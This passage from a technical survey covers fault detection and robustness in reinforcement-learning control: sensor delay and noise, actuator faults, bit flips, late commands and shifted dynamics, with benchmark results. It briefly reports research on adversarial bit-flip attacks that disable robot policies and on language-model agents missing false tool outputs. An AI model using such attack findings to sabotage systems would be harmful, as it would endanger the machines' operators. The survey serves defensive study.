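| DEXTER | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.63 |

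PEDM did little better than chance in almost every case, and its average score over all the tasks with noisy observations was 0.59. That figure slightly overstates its performance, because Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so an uninformative detector tends to score a little above 0.5 and never below it.

The failure makes sense because the errors, taken one at a time, have the same spread before and after the change. With one-step correlation at φ = 0.95, the typical jump from one error to the next shrinks to about 22% of its former size, so if anything the readings become smoother. With two-step correlation, neighbouring errors remain unrelated, so a method that compares only neighbouring readings has no change to detect. In Reacher, PEDM did well on one-step correlation, for reasons the paper does not explain, but fell back to 0.51 on two-step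 correlation.

The gap is clearer in the alarm times. On the bare series, PEDM's alarm never sounded within the 200 steps, while DEXTER's took 20 steps for one-step correlation and 28 for two-step. But with two-step correlation in Reacher at the middle noise level, DEXTER's alarm took 197 steps on average, barely better than no alarm.

When Nasvytis and colleagues applied the same noise to the simulator's true state instead of the readings, PEDM again averaged only 0.57. It does poorly because of the noise's pattern over time, regardless of where in the loop the noise enters.

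### Late readings

A delayed sensor accurately reports an earlier state. With a constant delay of k steps, oₜ = sₜ₋ₖ. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) lists the sources of delay in a control loop as collecting and transmitting the observation, computing the action, and transmitting and executing the action. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for robustness tests, separately simulates observation delay, action delay and an irregular control period, of which only observation delay is a sensor fault.

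Late readings look ordinary one at a time, as the previous section explained, and they also follow one another naturally. Only the actions no longer fit. Suppose the next state is f(s, a), with no randomness, and a monitor predicts each reading from the previous reading and the latest command. It then expects

f(oₜ, aₜ) = f(sₜ₋ₖ, aₜ)

but the reading that arrives is

oₜ₊₁ = sₜ₊₁₋ₖ = f(sₜ₋ₖ, aₜ₋ₖ)

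The two differ only in the action, so the residual is exactly zero whenever the present command equals the command from k steps ago. If a lander has coasted with its engines off for the last ten steps, a ten-step delay leaves the residual at zero. The residual changes only in the steps after the policy changes its command, and even then it is only as large as the difference one step of thrust makes. The readings also jump back to an earlier moment when the delay begins, but this happens only once. Of the nine faults in the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, delay was one of the two hardest to detect.

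A delay that does little harm may do a great deal if it grows slightly longer. When the cart from the earlier example acts on readings that are one step old, it overshoots and swings, but the swings die away. When the readings are two steps old, the swings grow without limit. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated robot-arm tasks. An agent that treated the latest available reading as current did well under short delays, but its performance fell quickly as the delays lengthened. An agent that paused until a fresh reading arrived completely failed most tasks within the time limit.

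In principle, a policy can compensate for a known, constant delay of k steps if it receives its last k commands along with the delayed state, because together these determine the present state, apart from randomness. But real delays are often unobservable and vary from moment to moment. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, also lists lost data packets and sensors that update at different times, which can mix readings of different ages in a single observation.

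A frozen sensor repeats its last good reading, so the delay in its observations grows by one step at every time step. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared frozen camera images with black ones, the visual form of a dropout to zero, in *Blackout vs. Freeze*. Their two robot-control models learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but they run in the same observe-and-act loop.

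When the wrist camera froze, the models' movement commands were almost identical to normal ones for the first 20 steps but had essentially nothing in common with them by steps 50 to 79. In simulation, one model succeeded in 21.3% of runs with a black wrist-camera image and in none with a frozen one. It displaced other objects in 5.3% of runs with the black image and 42.7% with the frozen one. On a physical arm, this model completed nine out of ten runs when the camera that views the whole scene went black and five out of ten when it froze. It completed no runs when the wrist camera had either fault.

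An old but believable image can be more dangerous than no image. *Homeward* (2026) found that readings only a quarter of a second old lowered the success rates of simulated robot policies by 15 to 48 percentage points. Those policies plan several steps at a time, and a plan made from an old state repeats movements the robot has already made.

### Measurements on physical robots

Some of these faults are normal on cheap hardware. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026) trained walking policies in simulation for the Mini Pupper 2, a four-legged robot that costs $300. Its motors report their positions but return roughly zero for speed and force, so 24 of the 60 inputs the policy learned to use are missing from the start.

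Estimating each joint's speed from successive positions amplifies the noise in the position readings, which has a standard deviation of about 0.1 radians. Dividing the difference between two readings by the 1/25 of a second between them multiplies its error by 25, and Weddington and colleagues measured a noise of 3.17 radians per second in the resulting speeds.

They then tested whether a bad reading is better than none by adding increasing noise to the joint readings and comparing the gait with the gait when all those readings were zero. Above a noise level of about 0.2, the noisy readings distorted the gait more than the zeros did. Switching off a bad channel may therefore help if a monitor can identify it. The threshold is rough because the test added noise to angles, speeds and forces together, although these have different units. The test also measured how closely the gait resembled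 the undisturbed one, which does not show whether the robot fell.

Memory helped a policy tolerate delayed joint readings in a test by Weddington and colleagues. They added 320 milliseconds to the delay used in training. A policy with recurrent memory kept swinging its leg with an amplitude of 0.49, while the swing of a policy without memory fell to 0.16. They fed both policies observations from the training simulator, so the altered commands had no effect on later readings. The test shows that the policy with memory kept commanding a leg swing, but not that the robot would have stayed on its feet.

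Much smaller delays can matter for a robot arm. The policies in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chose an action ten times a second and moved a real arm smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds. When the researchers raised the computing time from about 5 to 60 milliseconds, the arm jittered and performance dropped substantially. The sensors still worked, but their observations were too old by the time the arm moved. If the other delays stayed the same, the total delay was about 95 milliseconds, still less than one control step.

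The effect of losing a camera depends on the robot's task. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026), missing or random depth points did not reduce a walking policy's success rate and occasionally raised it slightly, apparently because the robot moved more cautiously. Disabling one camera also did little harm on most terrains, but the robot had trouble climbing high obstacles.

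Training matters at least as much. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a four-legged Unitree Go2 that walks with the help of a depth camera. The study simulated severe camera faults, including blocked images and strong noise, on five terrains that covered slopes, stairs and rough ground. A policy never trained to walk without terrain information failed all 100 runs on each terrain. The full system, which learned to walk using only its body sensors and falls back on them when the images become unreliable, completed 95 to 100 runs on each.

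Wang and colleagues also tested the full system on the physical robot, on flat ground and stairs. They covered the lens, shone a flashlight into it, waved a mirror in front of it and corrupted the depth images in software. The robot failed only under strong motion blur on stairs, where it succeeded in three of five trials at half a metre per second and two of five at one metre per second. Each condition had only five trials, but the falls and stairs were real, unlike in most of the evidence on sensor faults.

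### False tool outputs in language-model agents

For a language-model agent that calls software tools, the tool's output is the observation. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 1,920 trials of simulated tasks such as booking travel and managing files, with at most one tool fault per trial. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so some of that 58.8% is probably luck. The three reasoning variants noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts, but this doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because one pair was the same model with its thinking mode on and off. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) provides more direct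 evidence. Standard reinforcement learning improved agents in clean conditions, but much of the gain disappeared when instructions and tool feedback were unreliable.

The agent's own actions also affect whether it ever sees that a value is wrong. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 runs in which an agent relied on a false tool output and contradicting evidence appeared at some point. In 17 runs, the evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information. In the other 27, it appeared only afterwards, because the agent had not yet made the call that would have revealed it.

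## Actuator and computing faults, when the executed action is not the intended one

Even when a policy reads accurate sensors and chooses a good action, the machine may do something else, for example because a motor has seized or the computer has corrupted the policy's calculation. As before, a is the commanded action and ã is the executed one, and ã = a in a healthy machine. The table lists the common ways an actuator can break this equation, where b, c, p and u are constants.

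| Fault | Executed action after onset | Possible physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | ã = u, whatever the command | A valve jammed half open |
| Dead | ã = 0 | A motor without power |
| Weakened | ã = c · a, with c between 0 and 1 | A worn motor or a low battery |
| Offset | ã = a + b | A bent steering linkage |
| Intermittently repeating | ã is the previous executed action with probability p, and otherwise a | A loose connector or lost command packets |

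The zero in the second row means no force. Many robot motors take a target angle as their command, so a command of zero would make them turn to angle zero, which a dead motor cannot do. A dead motor also differs from a stuck one, because a leg folds if its knee motor is dead but stays rigid if the knee is stuck.

In a machine with several actuators, each can have its own fault. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) uses the formula ã = a + δ ⊙ a, where ⊙ multiplies each actuator's command by its own entry in δ. If δ is −0.3 for one motor and zero for the rest, that motor delivers 70% of its commanded value. The random version of the test draws each entry from a range centred on zero, so about half of the motors are stronger than normal, which wear would rarely cause.

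In the stuck-engine test by Mittag and colleagues, the simulator replaces the lander's command with one fixed action. It does this more often as the severity setting rises, and at every step at full severity. The lander can perform only one action at a time, so holding "fire the left engine" also prevents the main and right engines from firing. The fault is therefore closer to a jammed command line than to a single jammed engine, and presumably harsher.

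### The transition function the agent faces

Let F(ã | a) be the probability that the machine carries out ã when the policy commands a. For a completely dead main engine, F(nothing | main engine) = 1. Two things happen between the command and the next state s′. The fault determines ã, and then the world responds to ã according to the ordinary transition function P. Adding up every route to s′ gives the transition function that the policy now faces:

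P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ_ã F(ã | a) · P(s′ | s, ã)

With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral. The derivation assumes that the world responds only to the executed action and that the fault depends only on the current command.

Suppose the lander is falling, and firing the main engine slows it by the next step with probability 0.9. If it does nothing, a lucky gust slows it with probability 0.1. A loose connection then stops the engine from lighting on 30% of commands, so F(main | main) = 0.7 and F(nothing | main) = 0.3. The chance that a command to fire slows the craft is now

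0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

When the policy commands "nothing", the chance is still 0.1, so the fault has no effect until the policy next uses the engine. If the engine fails completely, the chance is 0.1 for both commands, and the policy can no longer brake.

The new probabilities are always a weighted average of the old ones, but a change in the physics is not limited to such averages. Stronger gravity might reduce the chance of slowing down to 0.02 under either command, and no weighted average of 0.9 and 0.1 equals 0.02. But thinner fuel could make the chance exactly 0.66 for the main engine and change nothing else, and then no one could distinguish it from the loose connection using only the recorded states and commands.

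Some faults also depend on the past. If an actuator intermittently repeats its previous action, the next executed action depends on the last one, which the lander's eight observations do not include, so the problem becomes partially observed. A delay between command and execution has a similar effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* writes it as sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ₋τ), so the next state depends on a command from τ steps ago. As with late readings, a policy that sees its own recent commands can compensate for a constant delay, but not for the repeating fault, because the commands don't show which ones were executed.

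### Why ordinary logs hide the fault

A typical log stores the state, action, reward and next state at each step. The logged action is the command, which is usually the only version the software has. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* follows this convention in its tests and withholds the executed action from the detectors, even though it is available in the simulator.

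After the main engine dies, the log still records "main engine" wherever the healthy policy would give that command. Every other command also matches the healthy policy, and for a while each state looks ordinary. But the craft keeps speeding up while the log records thrust, a mismatch that only someone who knows what thrust normally does would notice.

If the executed action were logged instead, the log would show "nothing" while the craft fell, which is normal physics. But the policy would seem to have chosen "nothing" in a state where it always fires. If both actions were logged, comparing a and ã would expose the fault, but this requires a thrust gauge, a current meter or some other sensor on the actuator, and that sensor can also fail. Cheap machines, such as the Mini Pupper 2 described earlier, may not have a working one.

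Changing the action labels in an old log cannot properly simulate an actuator fault, because a jammed engine sends the craft to places that are not in the log. Mittag and colleagues ran this fault in the live simulator, where their best detector reached an AUROC of 0.92.

### Training policies to expect wrong actions

A policy can practise with unreliable actuators before it meets one. The standard formulation comes from Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. They describe training as a game between the policy π and an adversary π̄, which proposes a harmful action ā in each state. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's power, and there are two versions of the game:

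- In the probabilistic version, the machine carries out the policy's action with probability 1 − α and the adversary's action with probability α.
- In the noisy version, the machine always carries out a blend of the two, ã = (1 − α)a + αā.

In both, the aim is the policy with the best worst-case reward:

max over π of min over π̄ of E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push, and the noisy version to a constant opposing force, such as extra weight on the robot. In the lander example, an adversary with α = 0.3 that always proposes "nothing" produces the same 0.66 as the loose connection. The probabilistic game therefore trains the agent against a whole family of altered transition functions at once. The designer only has to choose α, whereas earlier work on robust decision processes required the designer to specify that family, for instance as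 a range of possible masses.

The probabilistic game always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state. Either the policy or the adversary acts at each step, so unpredictable actions give the policy no advantage. In the noisy game both act together, and the best policy may have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Tessler and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges in the probabilistic game when it can compute values exactly, but the guarantee does not apply with neural networks. They trained policies for simulated robots, then tested them with random actions replacing the policy's own at various rates and with body masses outside the training range. In most tasks, both versions did better than ordinary training, even in tests without these disturbances. The probabilistic version did worse on a pole-balancing task. They suggest that the adversary may have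 been too strong for the policy to learn the task, or that settings tuned on a one-legged hopping robot did not suit pole balancing.

With α = 0.1, a typical setting in those experiments, this training covers less of a real actuator fault than the word "robust" suggests. Suppose commands range from −1 to 1. To imitate a dead motor in the noisy game, the adversary must make (0.9)a + (0.1)ā equal zero, which requires ā = −9a. This is possible only for commands with magnitude below about 0.11. The adversary can weaken a full-strength command to 0.8 at most. In the probabilistic game, the machine still executes 90% of commands on average, whereas a jammed valve executes none. This kind of training prepares a policy for slightly unreliable actuators. It may also help with a complete failure, but the theory does not guarantee this.

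Later work has kept the basic idea. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) develops the theory of the probabilistic version. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, add a bounded error instead, so that ã = a + δ and no component of δ exceeds ε. They also dispense with the separate adversary. During training they learn a second estimate of future reward, which assumes the worst permitted error at every later step:

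Q_adv(s, a) = r + γ · E[ min over δ of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ]

Training then improves the policy using a compromise between this pessimistic estimate and the usual one. The table gives average rewards for four simulated walking or running robots, first without action errors and then with the most damaging errors that Nie and colleagues could construct. TD3 is a standard training algorithm. The middle column shows whichever of the two 2019 methods scored higher.

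| Task | TD3 | 2019 methods | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |

The 2019 methods greatly reduced ordinary performance in the 2025 tests, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, although Tessler and colleagues had found that their training usually improved it. The two papers used different baselines, DDPG in 2019 and the stronger TD3 in 2025, which may explain part of the disagreement. Under the worst errors, even the best method lost more than half its reward on every task.

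Random errors within the same bounds did far less harm, and the plain TD3 policy still scored 8,985 on HalfCheetah. Gearbox wear isn't timed to do the most damage, so its effect should usually be closer to this score than to the worst case of 2,941. But wear can push in the same direction at every step, so its errors may not cancel out as independent random errors largely do.

### Failed legs and motors

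A limb that stops working can affect a robot very differently from these small errors. A standing robot stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its feet. If a four-legged robot loses the use of one leg, that area shrinks to a triangle, and a posture that was safe may now tip it over. If it loses the use of both hind legs, the two remaining feet enclose no area, so it has to rest some of its weight on its body or the failed legs.

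*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) tests four conditions in simulation and on a real robot: all motors working, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs. When one leg fails, the training reward encourages the robot to shift its centre of mass towards the area that its healthy legs support. The paper compares specialist policies for the separate conditions with a single network trained by a standard method. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) lists several other recent methods that train with motor faults, including one that adapts the gait when an actuator loses power.

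The lander gives a rough idea of the damage to a policy without such training. In Danesh and Fern's experiments, each change to the lander's dynamics, including altered engine power, cut its average score roughly in half. The effect of a motor failure depends on which joint has failed, whether it is limp or rigid, and what the robot was doing at the time, so a single figure for it would mean little.

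### Bit flips in the policy's computer

A computing fault occurs earlier in the control loop than an actuator fault such as a jammed motor. The damaged program outputs the wrong command, and the healthy machine executes it. The logged transitions still follow normal physics, whereas an actuator fault produces abnormal transitions from correct commands. A detector that only predicts the next state from the command may therefore miss a computing fault until the machine reaches unfamiliar states. Running a clean copy of the policy on the same observations would reveal the fault immediately, as would a checksum on the stored weights if the damage is there.

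The basic computing fault is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Policies on small machines often store each weight as an eight-bit whole number, and a flip can change that number slightly or drastically, depending on which bit it hits. For example, the number 3 is stored as 00000011. Flipping the last bit turns it into 2, flipping the second bit from the left turns it into 67, and flipping the first bit, which carries the sign, turns it into −125. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) names radiation as a cause and notes that flips can produce numerical errors or crash the whole system. Manufacturing defects and low supply voltage also flip bits.

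*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) was an early study of such faults in reinforcement learning. Wan and colleagues injected faults into policies for a small grid maze and for a simulated drone that had to fly as far as possible without a collision. In the maze, a bit flip that affected one decision hardly changed the success rate, because the policy could correct the mistake at the next step. A bit flip that stayed in memory did much more harm because it affected every later decision.

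The location of the flipped bits also mattered. For the drone, flips in the input image did relatively little harm because they corrupted only one frame, which contained plenty of redundant information. Temporary flips in the activations (the intermediate results inside the network) did more harm, and flips in the weights did the most, because the network reuses each weight many times across an image. Bits stuck at 1 were worse than bits stuck at 0 because the networks' weights contained about seven times as many 0 bits as 1 bits. A bit stuck at 1 was therefore more likely to be wrong, and the error tended to turn a small weight into a large one.

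As a remedy, Wan and colleagues recorded the normal range of values in each layer, added a 10% margin, and skipped any calculation that involved a value outside it. This doubled the success rate in the maze and increased the drone's flight distance by 39%, while adding less than 3% to the running time. The check cannot catch a wrong value that stays within the normal range.

Low voltage is a particularly awkward cause of faults because engineers may accept it on purpose, to save energy. At a given voltage, the same memory cells fail every time, so repeating the calculation does not help. In *BERRY*, Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2023) studied a simulated drone that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. The drone's weights took up 1.1 megabytes, or about nine million bits, so an error rate of 0.1% means roughly nine thousand wrong bits in the weights alone. The table shows the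 percentage of successful flights, with each figure averaged over 500 patterns of faulty bits.

| Share of wrong bits | Ordinary training | Training with bit errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| 0.01% | 84.0 | 88.6 |
| 0.1% | 69.2 | 84.4 |
| 0.5% | 48.6 | 79.2 |
| 1% | 33.0 | 74.8 |

For the right-hand column, each training step applied two updates, one computed with clean weights and the other with randomly flipped bits. Without this training, performance declines gradually, which is more worrying for an operator. At 0.1%, the drone still completed more than two thirds of its flights, so a few successful flights would not show that its memory was sound.

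Modern agents often combine several models, which can differ greatly in how many computing errors they tolerate. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that plays Minecraft. A large language model plans subtasks, such as "mine logs", and a smaller reinforcement-learning controller chooses the individual movements. They flipped bits in the results of the models' calculations and repeated each trial at least 100 times. Success collapsed when about 2 in 100 million bits were wrong in the planner, but only at about 1 in 10,000 in the controller.

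Xie and colleagues give two reasons why the planner is more sensitive to errors than the controller. One bad plan misdirects hundreds of movements, whereas the controller makes a new decision at every step, and it often has several acceptable choices. The planner's network also produces a few very large activation values, and a single error can distort the step that rescales all the others. The planner does about fifty times as much arithmetic per call, so the same error rate puts more errors into each call, but this difference seems too small to explain a gap of five thousand.

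The controller's tolerance also depended on when errors occurred, which an average over a whole run does not show. Errors mostly caused small detours while the agent was looking for trees, but they could stop it from finishing once it was chopping one down, which takes a precise sequence of strikes.

Bit flips chosen by an attacker can do far more damage than random ones. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. On one set of simulated tasks, a policy succeeded in 88% of runs with intact weights and 80% with 300 random flips. A handful of flips selected for maximum damage reduced its success to zero. On a physical arm, with the effect of the flips emulated in software, a different policy completed 14 of 20 trials when intact, 16 with random flips and none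 with the worst-case ones. Policies of this kind learn largely from demonstrations, but bit flips change stored weights however they were learned. Tests with random flips measure tolerance to radiation or wear and cannot show that a policy is safe from an attacker.

Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, disturbed the power supply and clock of a real microcontroller as it ran small reinforcement-learning programs. A disturbance after learning had ended briefly changed the chosen action and left the stored values intact, but one during learning could do lasting damage. The programs kept a table of the expected future reward for each action in each state, and updated each entry partly from the best entry for the next state. An infinite value in one entry can therefore spread to the entries for actions that lead to that state, which can't happen if the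 policy is frozen. In a simulated traffic-light controller, one infinite value corrupted less than 4% of the table but multiplied the vehicles' accumulated waiting time by 148.

A classic protection is to keep three copies of the table and take a majority vote. In traffic-light tests by Slooff and colleagues, this corrected all the corrupted values they injected. Voting does not protect anything the copies share, such as the reward they all receive or the code that counts the votes. The disturbances could also still halt the device.

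### Late commands and crashed software

A correct action can also arrive too late. The policy must deliver a new command every control period, and a slow or overloaded computer may miss the deadline. Spacecraft are one example, since processors that tolerate radiation are typically outdated and slow. For this reason, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues timed learned controllers on such hardware in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024).

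Many machines respond to a missed deadline by repeating the last command, which has the same effect as the intermittently repeating actuator. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a formula for the harm in a simple case where the command sets an object's acceleration. If the calculation takes k control periods of length d, and the repeated command is wrong by Δa, the object ends up off course by

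½ · |Δa| · (k · d)²

If the control period is 20 milliseconds and a calculation takes 90, the old command stays in force for five periods, or a tenth of a second. If the acceleration it commands is wrong by 2 metres per second squared, the object ends up one centimetre off. Doubling the delay to ten periods makes the error four centimetres, because the error grows with the square of the delay. The machine can reduce this error if it has a plan for the next few steps and corrects its movements with fresh position readings while it waits.

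*Revision, Not Restart* (2026) tests robot policies that plan four commands at a time. Any commands whose time has passed when the plan arrives are discarded. One baseline policy succeeded in 43.5% of runs when plans arrived on time, 40.9% when they were one step late and 37.5% when they were two steps late. With a delay of four steps, all four commands would have been discarded.

The best response to a slow computer depends on the policy. In *VLALagBench* (2026), robots had to release an object over a target moving at ten centimetres per second, and each calculation took 200 milliseconds. The robots could either pause during the calculation or keep moving on earlier commands. Continuing to move, rather than pausing, raised one policy's success from 48.5% to 81.5% and another's from 57% to 92%. A third policy improved only from 30% to 32%, and continuing to move could make it worse on a different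 task.

If the software crashes, no new commands arrive, and the outcome depends on what the actuators do by default. A motor may hold its last command, as if stuck, or switch off, as if dead. If the program instead restarts with an old version of the policy, the fault is harder to notice because the machine still executes sensible-looking commands on time.

A simple timer can detect a crash because the outputs stop, but wrong results that arrive on schedule may be more common. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) simulated 100,000 single-bit upsets in the unprotected control circuitry of a chip that runs neural networks on satellites. Most of the faults with a visible effect produced incorrect results, and relatively few made the chip hang.

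## Changes in how the world responds to actions

A robot can read its sensors correctly, compute a sensible command and carry it out exactly, and still end up in the wrong place because the world no longer responds as it did in training. A wet floor, a heavier load or a headwind can change the transition function P without damaging the robot.

Gu and colleagues distinguish internal shifts, which alter the robot's own body (its mass or torso length, for example), from external disturbances in its surroundings, such as wind, friction or a person who gets in the way. In one of their robot-arm tasks, a second arm interferes with the first. *Position* (2026), which argues that many deployed agents should keep learning, also lists seasonal variation and ageing hardware, and notes that some changes are periodic and others unpredictable.

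Wear can cause either an actuator fault or a change in the dynamics. A worn motor that delivers less force than commanded has an actuator fault. If a joint has stiffened but its motor still delivers the commanded force, the dynamics have changed.

### The same motion from different causes

A simplified lander shows how closely the two kinds of change can resemble each other. Let its vertical acceleration be

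acceleration = (c · u + w) / m − g

where u is the commanded thrust, c the share of it that the engine delivers, w the vertical force of the wind, m the mass and g gravity. In convenient units, a healthy lander has c = 1, w = 0, m = 1 and g = 1, and commands u = 3 when it fires the main engine.

| Change | Acceleration, engine on | Acceleration, engine off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 |
| Engine delivers half its thrust | 0.5 | −1 |
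| Mass doubles | 0.5 | −1 |
| Gravity is 2.5 times as strong | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Steady downward wind, w = −1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

All four changes look the same while the engine is on. Switching it off distinguishes the weak engine from stronger gravity, but no record of commands and vertical motion could distinguish the weak engine from the doubled mass. The policy may not need to distinguish these two, since doubling the command would correct both if the engine had thrust to spare. A mechanic could use a thrust gauge to tell whether to replace a part or unload the lander.

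Benchmarks often don't distinguish between altered actions and changes to the dynamics. Mittag and colleagues use a single test to represent a change in mass, friction or actuator strength. Haider and colleagues count altered actions as changes to the dynamics. This is reasonable when a detector only has to raise an alarm, but its score then gives little information about how well it detects each kind of change.

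### Sudden, gradual and intermittent changes

The same change can be easy or hard to notice depending on how it develops over time. Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NS-Gym*, a simulation library for changing environments, write the transition function as P(s′ | s, a, θ), where θ stands for physical quantities such as gravity or the mass of a pole. These quantities follow a rule of their own:

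θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, t)

The library has separate settings for when θ changes (at every step, periodically or at random) and how it changes (for instance, by a fixed amount or as a random walk).

In their lander tests, Mittag and colleagues scale the movement itself instead of a physical quantity. The simulator works out the normal change in state, Δsₜ = sₜ₊₁ − sₜ, and multiplies it by a factor kₜ before the policy acts again:

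s̃ₜ₊₁ = sₜ + kₜ · Δsₜ, with kₜ = 1 + 1.5σ · zₜ

Here σ is the severity, from 0 to 1, and zₜ is the time profile. Before the onset t\*, zₜ = 0 and the lander moves normally.

| Profile | zₜ after onset | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 1 | A robot drops its load |
| Ramp | The smaller of 1 and (t − t\*)/200 | Lubricant slowly runs out |
| Intermittent | 1 during each burst, 0 in between | Gusts of wind or patches of ice |
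| One action only | 1 when the policy commands a chosen action, otherwise 0 | Gravel that gives way only under hard braking |

Their benchmark includes every profile in the table except the intermittent one, which Gu and colleagues cover with disruptions at fixed or random intervals.

At a severity of 0.8, an abrupt change makes every movement 2.2 times its normal size from the first step. The ramp increases this factor by 0.006 per step, so ten steps after onset the movements are just 6% too large. The factor takes 200 of the remaining 334 steps to reach its full value. The best AUROC was 0.927 for the abrupt change and 0.869 for the ramp.

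These tests differ from real wear and payloads in two ways. The factor is never below 1, so the faulty lander always moves more than it should, while a heavy load or a stiff joint would usually make a machine respond less. And if the scaling covers position as well as speed, as the formula implies, a falling lander loses height 2.2 times as fast as its speed reading indicates. No change in mass or friction would cause that mismatch, which may make the fault easier to detect than a real one.

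### Why the states alone can look normal

An intermittent change leaves little trace in the states if the policy corrects its effects quickly. For example, the cart from the section on sensor faults moves back by 0.8 times its distance from position 0 at every step. If a gust pushes it to 0.5, its next positions are 0.1 and 0.02. All of these positions are familiar if the cart often started training runs half a unit from the centre. The only sign of the gust is the single step in which the cart moved to 0.5 when its command should have kept it at 0.

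The labelling problem described earlier for the main-engine fault also applies to gusts. If a benchmark counts every step after onset as abnormal and gusts are rare, even a detector that detects every gust will have an AUROC close to 0.5.

A change in the effect of one action can be hidden even while it is happening. For example, a cart might have a weak push command that adds 1 to its speed and a strong push command that adds 2. If the road surface changes so that the weak push also adds 2, the new speeds and the jumps between them are still familiar from training, so someone who sees only the speeds will assume that the policy chose a strong push. Comparing the speeds with the commands reveals a mismatch after every weak push.

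The main-engine fault in the tests by Mittag and colleagues is of this type. PEDM had the best AUROC on this fault, but it was only 0.636, even though PEDM takes the command into account. One cannot tell from this score how well PEDM recognises the altered steps without knowing how often the policy fires the main engine.

If the policy never takes the affected action, the change leaves no trace at all. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change "dormant" when the healthy and the changed system produce exactly the same distribution of runs τ under the current policy:

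p(τ | healthy system, π) = p(τ | changed system, π)

If only one action would reveal a change in the world and the agent never takes that action, no detector can do better than chance by watching, however much data it collects. The agent has to try the action deliberately. Nguyen and Huynh make this argument about weakened actuators, but it also applies to changes in the world. Their method sends test commands that each target one actuator and compares the response with the expected one. It detected about 20% of the changes when limited to two tests and 48% when limited to four. On a real machine, each test takes time and may carry risks.

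### Sudden changes in four simulated tasks

*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021), an early benchmark, changed gravity, masses, lengths and forces in CartPole and in Pendulum, where the agent swings up a single pendulum. In CartPole, the values ranged from a tenth to ten times normal. The best AUROC in CartPole was 0.993, for a pole four times the usual length, but this was the highest of five trials that averaged 0.883. In Pendulum, no trial exceeded 0.727. Each change lasted the whole run, so the tests did not measure how quickly a detector flags a change.

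In their 2023 paper, Haider and colleagues introduced the change at a random moment and kept it in force until the end of the run. They used four simulated tasks: CartPole, the runner HalfCheetah, the arm Reacher, and Pusher, in which an arm pushes an object to a target. For each task they trained a policy and recorded 50 normal runs for fitting the detectors. They then tested five disturbances, with 100 runs for each type:

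- All body parts become heavier or lighter by the same factor.
- A constant outside force acts on one part, such as the pole, the runner's front foot or the arm's forearm.
- The commanded action is multiplied by a constant.
- The commanded action has a constant added to it.
- The commanded action has random noise added to it.

Of the five disturbances, only the changed mass and the outside force are changes in the world as defined here. The other three are actuator faults. The published scores are averaged over all five, so they cannot show which kind is harder to detect.

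The minor disturbances were the 1% changes described earlier. Haider and colleagues made the severe ones large enough to visibly affect the policy without disabling it. The table gives the change in the policy's reward and then each detector's AUROC, first for minor and then for severe disturbances.

| | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in reward** | 0% / −2% | 0% / −15% | −1% / −9% | −1% / 12% |
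| Gaussian | 0.27 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.23 / 0.58 | 0.43 / 0.50 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.25 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.71 | 0.42 / 0.66 |
| Isolation forest | 0.23 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.57 | 0.39 / 0.49 |
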